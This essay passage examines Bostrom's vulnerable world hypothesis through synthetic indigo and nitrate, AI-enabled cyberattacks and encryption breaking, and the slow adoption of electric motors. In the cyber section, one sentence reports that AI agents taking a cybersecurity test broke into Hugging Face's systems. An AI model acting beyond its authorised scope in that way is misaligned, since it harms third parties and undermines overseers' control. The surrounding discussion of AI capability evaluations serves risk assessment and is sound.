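Type 2b may matter most for ordinary industry, because nobody involved has to be malicious. Bostrom guesses that about half the population would take part in something ruinous if it saved each of them perhaps less than 1 per cent of their annual income.

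### Objections to the hypothesis

None of the many inventions people have made has yet destroyed the civilization that made it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody was choosing inventions carefully. People disagree about how much luck it took, even with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three to one in two chance of leading to nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the chance of nuclear war has always been very low.

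A clean record limits how common black balls can be, but only loosely. Suppose, for illustration, that people have made a thousand inventions powerful enough to count. If 0.3 per cent of such inventions were black balls, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of having had none so far, and a 26 per cent chance of at least one in the next hundred. The calculation holds only if future inventions resemble past ones. They may be more destructive because they give people more power, or less so because each new one adds to an already large stock of defences.

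Many inventions help defenders. Better sensors can find smuggled material, and better medicine can contain a disease. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, and he recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But he thinks some weapons, possibly including nuclear weapons, may never have an adequate defence. Even when a defence is possible, it has to arrive in time.

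The hypothesis also includes no estimate of how likely a black ball is, or when someone might draw one. No number of safe years could refute it, because the next invention might always be a black ball. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His paper is mainly about what would follow if it were true. His position is fair, but it makes the hypothesis weak evidence for the second step. The "easy nukes" scenario shows that a ruinous discovery is conceivable, but physics turned out not to allow that one.

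The missing estimate of the chance of a black ball matters more for Bostrom's remedies, which are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a device that everyone would wear around their neck and that would constantly record sound and video. He acknowledges that such powers could help a despotic government stay in power indefinitely, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Someone who puts the chance of a black ball at one in a thousand should accept far less surveillance than someone who puts it at one in two.

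### What AI changes

AI can speed up theory and design work, but knowledge has not been the main barrier to nuclear weapons for a long time. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, and Bostrom writes that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. The difficulty of producing fissile material has held back nearly everyone else. More than eighty years after Trinity, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

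AI doesn't make enriched uranium less scarce. Governments guard it, inspectors track it, and seismometers around the world monitor for underground tests. These barriers could weaken if AI helped somebody find a much cheaper way to enrich uranium, which is why Bostrom would discourage such research. But whoever found a method like that would still have to build the equipment and get it to work, and AI has sped up those stages of research least.

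Large colliders are just as hard to obtain. Only a few laboratories have one, and a new one takes many years to plan and build, so physicists have time to check its safety. AI could help by repeating the calculations and looking for gaps. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and AI systems could do some of the work on both sides. But the systems would not be fully independent, because those trained on the same textbooks could share a mistaken theory, as physicists in Kelvin's day did.

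Faster theoretical progress is most dangerous when the ingredients for a weapon are already widely available and the only protection is that nobody knows how to make it. Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory publishing a paper and a blogger explaining the following week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to react.

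## How synthetic indigo and nitrate ruined exporters

A discovery can also ruin people financially without injuring anyone, if it provides a cheaper way to make what they sell for a living. German chemists did this twice in about thirty years, first to the indigo planters of British India and then to the nitrate mines of Chile. Most of the world gained from both new products.

### Indigo from plants and from coal tar

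Indigo is the blue dye used for jeans. On plantations in Bengal and Bihar, workers soaked the leaves of the indigo plant in vats until they fermented, beat the liquid to mix in air, then boiled and dried the blue sediment and cut it into cakes. Kumar's *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo* describes how European planters used contracts and coercion to make peasants grow the crop for very low pay. The profits went to the planters and to European shippers, insurers, bankers and brokers.

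The indigo trade was an obvious target for chemists. Between 1880 and 1896, the world's plant indigo was worth an average of 80 million marks a year, as Kumar (2007) notes in *Plantation science*. That was about equal to the combined turnover of all the European factories that made dyes from coal tar.

The chemist Adolf Baeyer began working on indigo in 1865 and synthesised it by two routes, in 1878 and 1880. The German company BASF immediately tried to sell a product based on the second route, but it cost twice as much as natural indigo and few printers wanted it. In 1890 Carl Heumann in Zurich found a route that started from naphthalene, which is cheap and abundant in coal tar. BASF and its rival Hoechst bought the rights, and after seven years of development BASF launched synthetic indigo in July 1897. BASF's *Who we are* puts the total investment at 18 million gold marks, more than the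 company's share capital at the time.

The synthetic dye was purer and more uniform than the natural one, and its makers kept reducing its cost. Indian producers cut their prices drastically, according to Macmillan's *Global Trade*, but it did not save them:

| Date | State of the natural indigo trade |
|---|---|
| 1895–6 | Exports from Calcutta at their peak |
| 1903 | Lower Bengal had stopped producing |
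| 1905–6 | Calcutta's exports below a fifth of the peak |
| 1913 | India's exports about 6 per cent of their 1895 level |
| 1914 | Natural indigo about 4 per cent of world use |

The 1914 figure comes from MAP Academy. The 1913 figure is less reliable because it comes from a history website, *the chemical era*, which says exports fell from 187,000 tons to 11,000. The unit is almost certainly wrong, since Silhouettes Costumes, another popular site, puts world output of plant indigo in 1897 at only 19,000 tons. The export figures would be plausible in hundredweight. But the two sites show a similar percentage fall, as Silhouettes Costumes says world output dropped to 1,000 tons by 1914, a loss of about 95 per cent.

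Nearly all of this happened before the First World War, so the war can't explain it. If anything, the war helped the planters by cutting Britain off from German dyes. By November 1916 the British government had appointed an expert committee on natural indigo (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 November 1916 vol 87 cc617-8W*, 1916), but the industry revived only slightly.

### Why research did not save the planters

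The planters had plenty of warning, since Baeyer had synthesised indigo seventeen years before BASF began selling it. But several other artificial blues had failed to win over buyers, and the planters saw no urgency. They ignored the agricultural chemist John Voelcker when he advised them to pay for a thorough scientific study of their own process.

Indigo planters responded quickly once synthetic indigo was on sale. They and the government set up five research stations in Bihar between 1898 and 1904. Britain refused a protective tariff because it believed in free trade, but by 1903 the colonial state was paying for all the research. The chemists achieved very little. The best result came from botany. By mid-1903, researchers had found that a Javanese variety of the plant gave 50 per cent more dye. That could reduce the cost of each kilogram of dye by a third at most, and the planters had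 already lost most of their market.

Planters and their creditors had a great deal to lose. One leading planter claimed that investment in the industry totalled £4.5 million. But the trade was small for India as a whole. Even if India had produced all the world's plant indigo, worth 80 million marks (about £4 million) a year, that would have come to roughly threepence for each of its nearly 300 million people. Losing the trade could ruin a district but could hardly change India's output per person.

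How the growers fared is less clear. They lost a crop that had paid them badly, and growers in Bengal had rebelled against it in the 1860s. But some planters passed their losses on to tenants. In Champaran, one of Bihar's indigo districts, planters raised rents in return for releasing tenants from the duty to grow indigo. The resulting dispute led to Mohandas Gandhi's first major campaign in India, in 1917.

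### Chile's dependence on nitrate

Chile depended on nitrate far more than India did on indigo. Sodium nitrate, or saltpetre, contains nitrogen in a form plants can absorb, and manufacturers also used it to make explosives. The richest deposits lay in the Atacama Desert, which Chile took from Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in 1883. *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, from 1914-1918-online, reports that Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the world's nitrogen in the 1890s.

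At its peak, nitrate brought in more than three-quarters of Chile's export earnings and over half of its government revenue, according to *From Boom to Bust* (Rodríguez-Morales, 2026). Nitrate's share of national output is less certain. *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016) cites one estimate of about 30 per cent for 1900 to 1920 and another that averages 18 per cent for 1880 to 1930. The industry employed only about 44,500 people in 1919, or 3.3 per cent of the workforce, so most Chileans depended on nitrate indirectly, through the taxes it raised and the imports it paid for.

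Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, but most plants can't use it in that form. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber combined it with hydrogen in his laboratory to make ammonia, using high pressure and a catalyst:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch of BASF turned this into an industrial process, and the company opened the first plant in 1913. Another German chemist, Wilhelm Ostwald, had developed a way to convert ammonia into nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives. With both methods, Germany could make fertilizer and munitions without Chilean nitrate.

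Chilean nitrate already had a competitor before Haber's process. In 1913 Chile produced 2.8 million tonnes of nitrate, while coal-producing countries made 1.5 million tonnes of another fertilizer, ammonium sulphate, in thousands of works. Chile's share of world nitrogen fertilizer had fallen to 55 per cent before the new ammonia plant using Haber's process could have had any effect.

### Separating the discovery from the war and the Depression

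González Miranda and colleagues measured five slumps in the nitrate trade, each from the last good year to the worst one:

| Slump | Fall in exports | Fall in workers | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–15 | 33% | 17% | War closed the German market |
| 1918–19 | 69% | 22% | Peace ended the demand for munitions |
| 1920–22 | 60% | 45% | Farm demand was weak and buyers had large stocks |
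| 1925–27 | 34% | 23% | World trade was prosperous |
| 1929–33 | 92% | 86% | The Great Depression |

Germany bought 38 per cent of Chile's nitrate in 1912. During the First World War, the Allied blockade cut this to nothing by 1915, which pushed the Germans to build synthetic nitrate plants much faster. Meanwhile, the Allies bought so much nitrate for explosives that Chile's exports reached a record of almost 3 million tonnes, and few Chileans noticed that they were permanently losing Germany, their best customer.

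Historians have usually dated the end of the nitrate era to the Depression. González Miranda and colleagues argue for 1919, when the munitions trade stopped and German farmers did not go back to buying Chilean nitrate. Exports would have fallen that year even if Haber had never made ammonia. Their volume later recovered, reaching 2.9 million tonnes in 1929, close to the wartime record, according to Riveros (2009) in *La gran depresión (1929-1932) en Chile*.

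Prices and market share support the earlier date better than volume does. A tonne of nitrate sold for $86.50 in 1920 but never for more than $50 from 1922 onwards. Chile's share of world output fell from 55 per cent in 1913 to 24 per cent in 1922, although 1922 was an unusually bad year. By the mid-1920s Chile could still sell large amounts of nitrate, but its competitors largely set the price.

Then nitrate exports collapsed to 243,000 tonnes in 1932. Chile's copper exports give a rough idea of how much of this was due to the Depression, because copper had no synthetic competitor. They fell to a third of their 1929 level. If nitrate exports had fallen by the same proportion, Chile would have exported about 965,000 tonnes, four times the actual figure, though farmers and copper buyers may react differently to a depression. Nitrate also never regained its old importance when world trade recovered,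 which is stronger evidence that the Depression was not the only cause.

Chile caused some of the damage itself. The ore's average nitrate content fell from 26 per cent in 1903 to 15 per cent in 1930, yet most firms kept an old refining method that wasted poor ore. The government had set its export tax when the ore was about half nitrate and did not lower it as costs rose. *Nitrate Export Collapse and the Great Depression* (2003) concludes that the tax could not adapt to changing conditions. Alejandro Bertrand, an expert on the trade, had warned about foreign competitors since 1910, but people thought he was exaggerating. In the 1920s the Guggenheims, an American mining family, introduced a better way to refine poor ore. *Nitrate Industry* reports that this slowed the decline but did not stop it.

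Indigo and nitrate both took about a quarter of a century to go from the laboratory to the ruin of the older trade, but they spent that time very differently:

| | Indigo | Nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory synthesis | 1878–1880 | 1909 |
| Industrial production | 1897 | 1913 |
| Exports down by more than 80 per cent | 1905–6 | 1932 |
| Laboratory to factory | 17 to 19 years | 4 years |
| Factory to ruin | about 8 years | about 19 years |

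If AI had helped Baeyer and BASF, it would mainly have shortened the years before the 1897 launch, when the chemists were looking for a cheap way to make indigo. Progress in the eight years after the launch depended more on factories and customers. With a shorter search, the planters would have had less warning, but they made so little use of the warning they got that the outcome might have been much the same.

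### What became of Chile

By one index, Chile's total output fell by almost half between 1929 and 1932. By another estimate, which covers more of the economy, it fell by a third. According to Riveros, total output returned to its 1929 level only in 1940. Output per person must have taken longer to recover, because the population was growing. If the population grew by about 1.5 per cent a year, output per person in 1940 was still about 15 per cent below its 1929 level. Growing at an ordinary rate of 2 per cent a year, it would have needed about eight more years to catch up.

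That would be a slow recovery, but not an unrecoverable outcome by the test of level. It also overstates the effect of synthetic nitrate, because 1929 was a boom year and the Depression caused much of the fall. Whether Chile returned to its old path is harder to say, because that path depended on a near-monopoly that Chile was already losing.

Chile's government finances broke down faster than the rest of its economy. In the late 1920s the government had borrowed heavily abroad to pay for public works. By 1930, payments on the debt equaled almost half of export earnings, and in 1931 the government stopped paying. It then covered its deficits by creating money, which caused high inflation in 1932 and 1933. From 1933 it balanced its budget.

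The miners suffered most directly. In the slump of 1919, nitrate works in the province of Tarapacá laid off about 5,000 men in two days. The authorities wanted the unemployed to leave, and within about five weeks had shipped out nearly 8,400 workers, most of them to Peru. After 1929 the whole mining workforce shrank from about 91,000 to 39,000 in two years. Chile had no unemployment benefits, and many miners and their families ended up in public shelters and soup kitchens in Santiago.

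The aftermath differed greatly by region. Rodríguez-Morales compared the northern nitrate provinces, and separately Santiago and Valparaíso, with weighted combinations of other provinces chosen to estimate what would have happened without the collapse. In the north, industry did not expand to replace nitrate. If anything, it shrank slightly, and it became about 7 per cent more concentrated in a few branches. In Santiago and Valparaíso, where the nitrate companies had their offices and banks, industrial production rose to roughly three to seven times what the comparison predicted.

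That estimate is large enough to doubt, especially since no mixture of smaller provinces closely resembles a capital city. Chile also raised tariffs and could afford few imports, which helped its manufacturers whatever happened to nitrate. The contrast between the regions is more believable than the exact numbers. Managers and investors could move into textiles or chemicals, while a nitrate refinery in the desert could not be used for anything else.

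Copper helped the north more than manufacturing did. Copper production there rose after the nitrate collapse, and miners could use much the same skills. Rodríguez-Morales found no large-scale depopulation, so copper and other local work probably kept many people in the region, though others had left for Santiago. Copper later became Chile's main export. Chile was lucky that the same desert contained another valuable mineral, and a region without one might have done much worse.

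### Why the losses stayed regional

Suppose a country exports goods worth £1,000 a year, and a foreign factory starts supplying the same goods for £400. The buyers save £600. If the exporters find no other work, they lose £1,000, and the world is £400 worse off. If they earn £400 from other work, the world breaks even, and anything above that is a net gain. A significant, lasting worldwide loss would therefore require many exporters to remain idle or nearly idle.

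Chile had about 4 million people in 1930, or 0.2 per cent of the world's population. For the same mechanism to do comparable damage worldwide, a discovery would have to make a large share of all workers and equipment worthless at about the same time, and leave no alternative industry like the copper mining that Chile turned to. A substitute for a single commodity would affect far too small a share. Failed loans could spread the damage further, as when Chile stopped paying its foreign creditors, but they would have to start a much wider crisis to do comparable damage worldwide.

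These two discoveries also brought very large gains. By the usual estimates, synthetic fertilizer now helps feed between two-fifths and half of humanity. But the same chemistry let Germany keep making explosives under the blockade, which probably prolonged the First World War.

Synthetic nitrogen has also made the world's food supply depend on ammonia plants, a risk that Chile's collapse did not pose. At its peak, Chile exported about 3 million tonnes of nitrate a year, containing roughly half a million tonnes of nitrogen. Farmers now use about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year. If something disabled the world's ammonia plants for several years, no mine could replace them, and billions of people would be short of food.

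## Software flaws and broken encryption

Synthetic indigo and nitrate took years to ruin anyone, partly because BASF had to build factories first. But anyone who learns of a software flaw can use it the same day against every computer that runs the program, and can pass it on at no cost. A faster way to break encryption would spread just as easily. These attacks work without the victim adopting anything, whereas people who expect AI to change the economy slowly are mostly thinking of useful products, which customers have to adopt.

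### What AI systems could do by late 2026

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do things its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is an update that fixes it. Until recently, finding serious vulnerabilities and writing exploits took rare skill.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on a company network to measure how much of this work AI can do alone. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for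 the next best model.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts.

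In a task of 32 steps, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 96.3 per cent of steps would finish three times in ten, and one that succeeded at 98.4 per cent would finish six times in ten.

These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the models started each attempt with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

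In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model earns the rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and produced working exploits for them. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the rating obliged it to delay parts of the release and restrict access, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

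An accident in July gave some evidence from outside the test environment. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI now guards against unauthorised actions by its models as well as malicious users.

### How quickly an attack can follow a discovery

By custom, researchers who find a serious software flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish. Attackers used to need time after a flaw was published to turn it into a working exploit. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warns that AI can cut that time from weeks to hours.

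Suppose a bank needs 14 days to test and install a patch. If attackers need 21 days to write an exploit, the bank finishes a week early. If they need one day, the bank is vulnerable for 13 days, and doubling its speed would still leave it vulnerable for six. The bank also can't safely skip testing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide, and ESRB cites estimates that this cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

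Attacks are also getting cheaper. In *A Mythos moment?*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos Preview and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. The lower figure is the price of the same amount of computing on models that may well fail at the attack. But prices for a given ability have been falling fast, so it may be a reasonable guess at what a capable attack will cost in a few years.

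Financial authorities reacted within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. In May the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that the best models were already more capable than a skilled practitioner, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the European Systemic Risk Board formally warned in July that such models were a source of systemic risk, and that the European Central Bank wrote to large banks.

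In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to G20 finance ministers. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that he told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also asked governments to support the safe release of models and financial institutions to make sure they could recover from an attack (FSB, 2026).

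The authorities noticed quickly, but warning about software flaws does not fix them. The ESRB judged that no fully effective framework for reducing the risk yet existed.

### Whether defenders can get there first

The same models can also help people find flaws in order to fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected companies early access to their strongest cyber models for this purpose. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that new reports of critical vulnerabilities in all software rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026. They warn that such counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and the security profession.

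More reported flaws can be good news, because each patched flaw is one fewer for attackers to find. Suppose a program contains 100 serious flaws and its maker uses an AI model to find and fix 90 of them. If attackers later search with a similar model, many of the flaws it would have found will probably already be fixed. Early access to a model therefore helps defenders most when attackers have similar tools. AI could also help programmers write machine-checked proofs that software is free of certain kinds of error, as it now writes proofs in mathematics.

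Attackers also have an advantage, because they need only one way in, while defenders must protect every system all the time. Many organisations run old software that nobody maintains, or depend on volunteers who can't write patches as fast as AI finds flaws. Firms may also spend too little on looking for flaws, since a bank that finds one in shared software pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions coordinate their searches and share the results.

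Early access helps only the institutions that get it, and European institutions got it late and not in every member state. The ESRB reports that by July Anthropic had suspended its programme, citing American export controls.

The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to gain more in the long term, as they did with earlier technologies. Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, considers the balance between attackers and defenders uncertain. The Firefox figures support some optimism about software whose maker is active and well equipped, but they are weak evidence about a hospital's twenty-year-old database.

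### What public-key encryption protects

When a customer opens a bank's website, public-key encryption lets the customer's computer and the bank's agree on a secret key, even though they have never communicated before and strangers may be listening. It uses pairs of keys, each made up of a public key that anyone may see and a private key that its owner keeps secret.

In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. Finding them is easy for 3,233, which is 53 × 61. For the 617-digit numbers in common use, the best known method needs about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would take about 160 million years.

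The private key also produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists web traffic, software updates, passports and access to cloud computers among the things that depend on elliptic curves, the main alternative to RSA. Forged signatures could do more damage than stolen secrets. An attacker who could sign as a software company could send out a malicious update that looked genuine, without needing to find a flaw.

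Other parts of the payment system would survive. Once two computers share a key, they switch to symmetric encryption, which uses the same key at both ends and relies on different mathematics. The chip in a bank card already shares a secret key with the issuing bank, which uses that key to approve most chip payments.

### A quantum computer or a mathematical surprise

Quantum computers are the best-known threat to public-key encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer break both RSA and elliptic curves. The basic units of these machines, called qubits, make frequent errors, so a useful machine needs a great many of them to correct one another. Estimates of how many have fallen quickly:

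| Target | Date of estimate | Physical qubits needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | 2019 | about 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Elliptic curves with 256-bit keys | March 2026 | under 500,000 | minutes |

The estimate for elliptic curves is nearly twenty times lower than earlier ones. Another proposal, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), uses individual atoms as qubits and more efficient error correction. Existing machines have a few hundred to a few thousand qubits, and engineers have not yet made error correction work at anything near the necessary scale.

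The estimates fell mostly because of better theory, the kind of research AI speeds up most. After Babbush and colleagues published the 2026 estimate, people competed in an open contest to improve the slowest part of the calculation. By late July the best entry scored more than 50 per cent below the reference design, though the two use different accounting rules. Żarski and colleagues call this progress "partly AI-assisted", so it is unclear how much of it would have happened without AI.

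Keeping such results secret doesn't work for long. Babbush and colleagues withheld their design and published only a mathematical proof that it existed. By June other researchers had published a design that needed similar resources. Craig Gidney, who worked on the original, explains that announcing a secret solution is a good way to get more people to look for it.

Even a quantum computer that could break encryption would leave time to respond. Building one would take years and a lot of equipment, so other people would probably notice. The first machines would also be few and slow. A machine that took ten minutes to break each key could break about 50,000 keys a year, out of the billions in use.

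A mathematical method for ordinary computers would have none of these limits. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers has to be hard. A method about four billion times faster than the best known one would cut the 160 million years to two weeks, and later improvements might cut the time further. The method could spread as a file, and everyone who had it could attack at once. An intelligence agency or criminal group that found it first would have good reason to keep it secret.

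Mathematicians have looked for such a method for decades without success, and it may not exist. Their failure is reassuring, but it became less so in 2026, when AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for even longer.

### How far the replacement has got

Cryptographers have been preparing for quantum computers for years. In August 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, published three standards for encryption and signatures that should resist attacks by them. A fourth was still unfinished at the end of September 2026. Common software such as OpenSSL and Java already supports the new methods, and Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can now replace their methods of exchanging secret keys at little cost. Signatures are harder to replace, and small devices on slow radio links are harder to upgrade.

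An unexpected mathematical result could break the new standards. Two of the three rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK, another lattice method, had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation as a candidate for a later signature standard. Then *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) showed that an attacker could reduce HAWK's underlying problem to one about half the size. The number of steps in such attacks grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so halving the size reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. An attack that needed 2¹²⁸ steps would need about 2⁶⁴, which a rich organisation could manage.

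Both authors work at Anthropic, whose model Claude helped find the attack, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July. Nobody lost money, because HAWK was still experimental. The result is the clearest evidence so far that AI can find weaknesses in encryption that experts have missed, though it did not break the two lattice standards. It also shows the value of finding such weaknesses before anyone relies on the system.

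The best protection is to use a variety of cryptographic methods. NIST's third standard uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, and the agency has also chosen a key-exchange method that doesn't use lattices. Many programs already combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

If every public-key method failed at once, symmetric encryption would probably still work. A thousand banks would need about 500,000 shared keys for every pair to communicate directly, but only 1,000 if each bank shared one with a central hub. Couriers could deliver those 1,000 keys, but giving new keys to billions of customers would take much longer.

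### What a very bad attack would cost

NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack on record, began in Ukraine in June 2017 and spread around the world within hours. Western governments blamed the Russian military. The attack destroyed data at companies including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw it exploited more than three months earlier, though NotPetya could also reach some patched machines. The White House put the damage at $10 billion, about as much as the world economy produced in an hour.

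In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system. The average loss to the world economy was $3.5 trillion over five years, and the worst version reached $16 trillion. The table compares these figures with Bostrom's threshold for devastation:

| Event | Estimated loss | Share of one year's world output |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | over $5 billion for the Fortune 500 alone | about 0.005% |
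| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | about 0.01% |
| Lloyd's scenario, average | $3.5 trillion | about 3% |
| Lloyd's scenario, worst version | $16 trillion | about 15% |
| Bostrom's threshold | over half of output for more than ten years | over 500% |

Even the worst version is less than a thirtieth of the threshold. But Lloyd's modelled a single attack, and AI could let many groups attack at once. Until now the financial system has coped partly because successful attacks were rare and seldom overlapped. The ESRB describes three scenarios of increasing severity, from scattered thefts at small institutions to disruption of the whole system, but gives no probabilities.

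Some cyber losses are transfers of wealth. A thief who empties an account makes its owner poorer but doesn't destroy any houses or machines. Banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but most cryptocurrencies have no way to do this. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins sit in dormant accounts that a quantum computer could eventually open. The owners would lose these bitcoins permanently, but the theft would barely affect what the world can produce.

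### What could make the damage last

After the NotPetya attack, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Its ships, ports and staff were unharmed, so it could resume normal work once its computers were running again. Backups help only if an attack can't reach them, and NotPetya had wiped almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's network. Luckily, a power cut had kept one machine offline at an office in Ghana, and the company recovered the data from there.

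Recovery would take longer if attackers quietly changed records instead of deleting them. If a bank's balances had been wrong for six months, the backups from those months would be wrong too, and staff would have to reconstruct the accounts from other evidence. Damage to equipment would be worse, because large power transformers can take two years or more to replace and little else in the region could operate without electricity. AISI's second simulation involved industrial equipment, though it also lacked active defenders. Even this damage would probably last years rather than decades if factories elsewhere could still make the parts.

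The loss would last decades only if attackers could keep breaking each rebuilt network soon after it was restored. That would resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where rebuilding brings the danger back. Unlike in that world, though, firms could protect themselves, at great cost, by keeping essential machines off the internet and going back to cash, paper and private lines.

World output per person in 1990, when few firms used the internet, was roughly half to two-thirds of today's. A world without the internet might produce more than that, because it would keep most of the medicines, crops and machines invented since 1990, or less, because it has closed the branches and offices where people once did the work by hand. A permanent fall to the 1990 level would count as unrecoverable. But for that to happen, attackers would have to keep their advantage indefinitely, even over defenders with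 the same AI, and ESRB expects the advantage to pass to the defenders.

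## The slow spread of electric motors and of AI in firms

Most inventions have little effect on an economy until thousands of firms have bought them, installed them and reorganised their work, whereas an attacker can exploit a software flaw without the victim's cooperation. People who doubt the third step, that a discovery would come into use fast, point mainly to how slowly firms have adopted past inventions. Their favourite example is the electric motor, which took about forty years to transform American factories.

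### From line shafts to electric motors

In 1990 computers were spreading rapidly, but productivity growth was disappointingly slow. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) looked for a precedent in the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. A factory probably first used it to run machinery a year later (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

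In most factories of the time, one steam engine or water wheel drove everything. It turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, many firms adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The biggest gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor.

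Unit drive let engineers design a factory around the flow of work instead of the drive shafts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how firms could build single-storey factories, arrange machines to move materials through quickly, and stop one department for changes while the others kept working. The buildings were also lighter, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting.

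The table combines Devine's figures with David and Wright's estimate of the motors' share in 1919:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under about 20% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per unit of capital fell by half over forty years, then rose by half in the next ten. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so the cause must have been common to most of manufacturing.

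### Why firms kept their old factories

Electricity was expensive at first. Its price fell substantially only after about 1914, when large central power stations were replacing factories' own small generators.

Manufacturers also already owned working factories. Suppose an old steam-driven factory makes a product for £100, excluding the building, which was paid for long ago. A new electric factory could make it for £85, but paying for the new building would add £25. The owner is better off keeping the old factory, although anyone building from scratch would choose electricity. David and Wright think this largely explains why electrification was slow before the 1920s, when good conditions for investment led firms to build many new plants. Some older factories still ran on line shafts in the 1960s.

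Electricity was only one cause of the surge in the 1920s. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year arrived in the United States. The war and then new laws ended this immigration, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. History News Network adds that workers who controlled their own machines made more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts.

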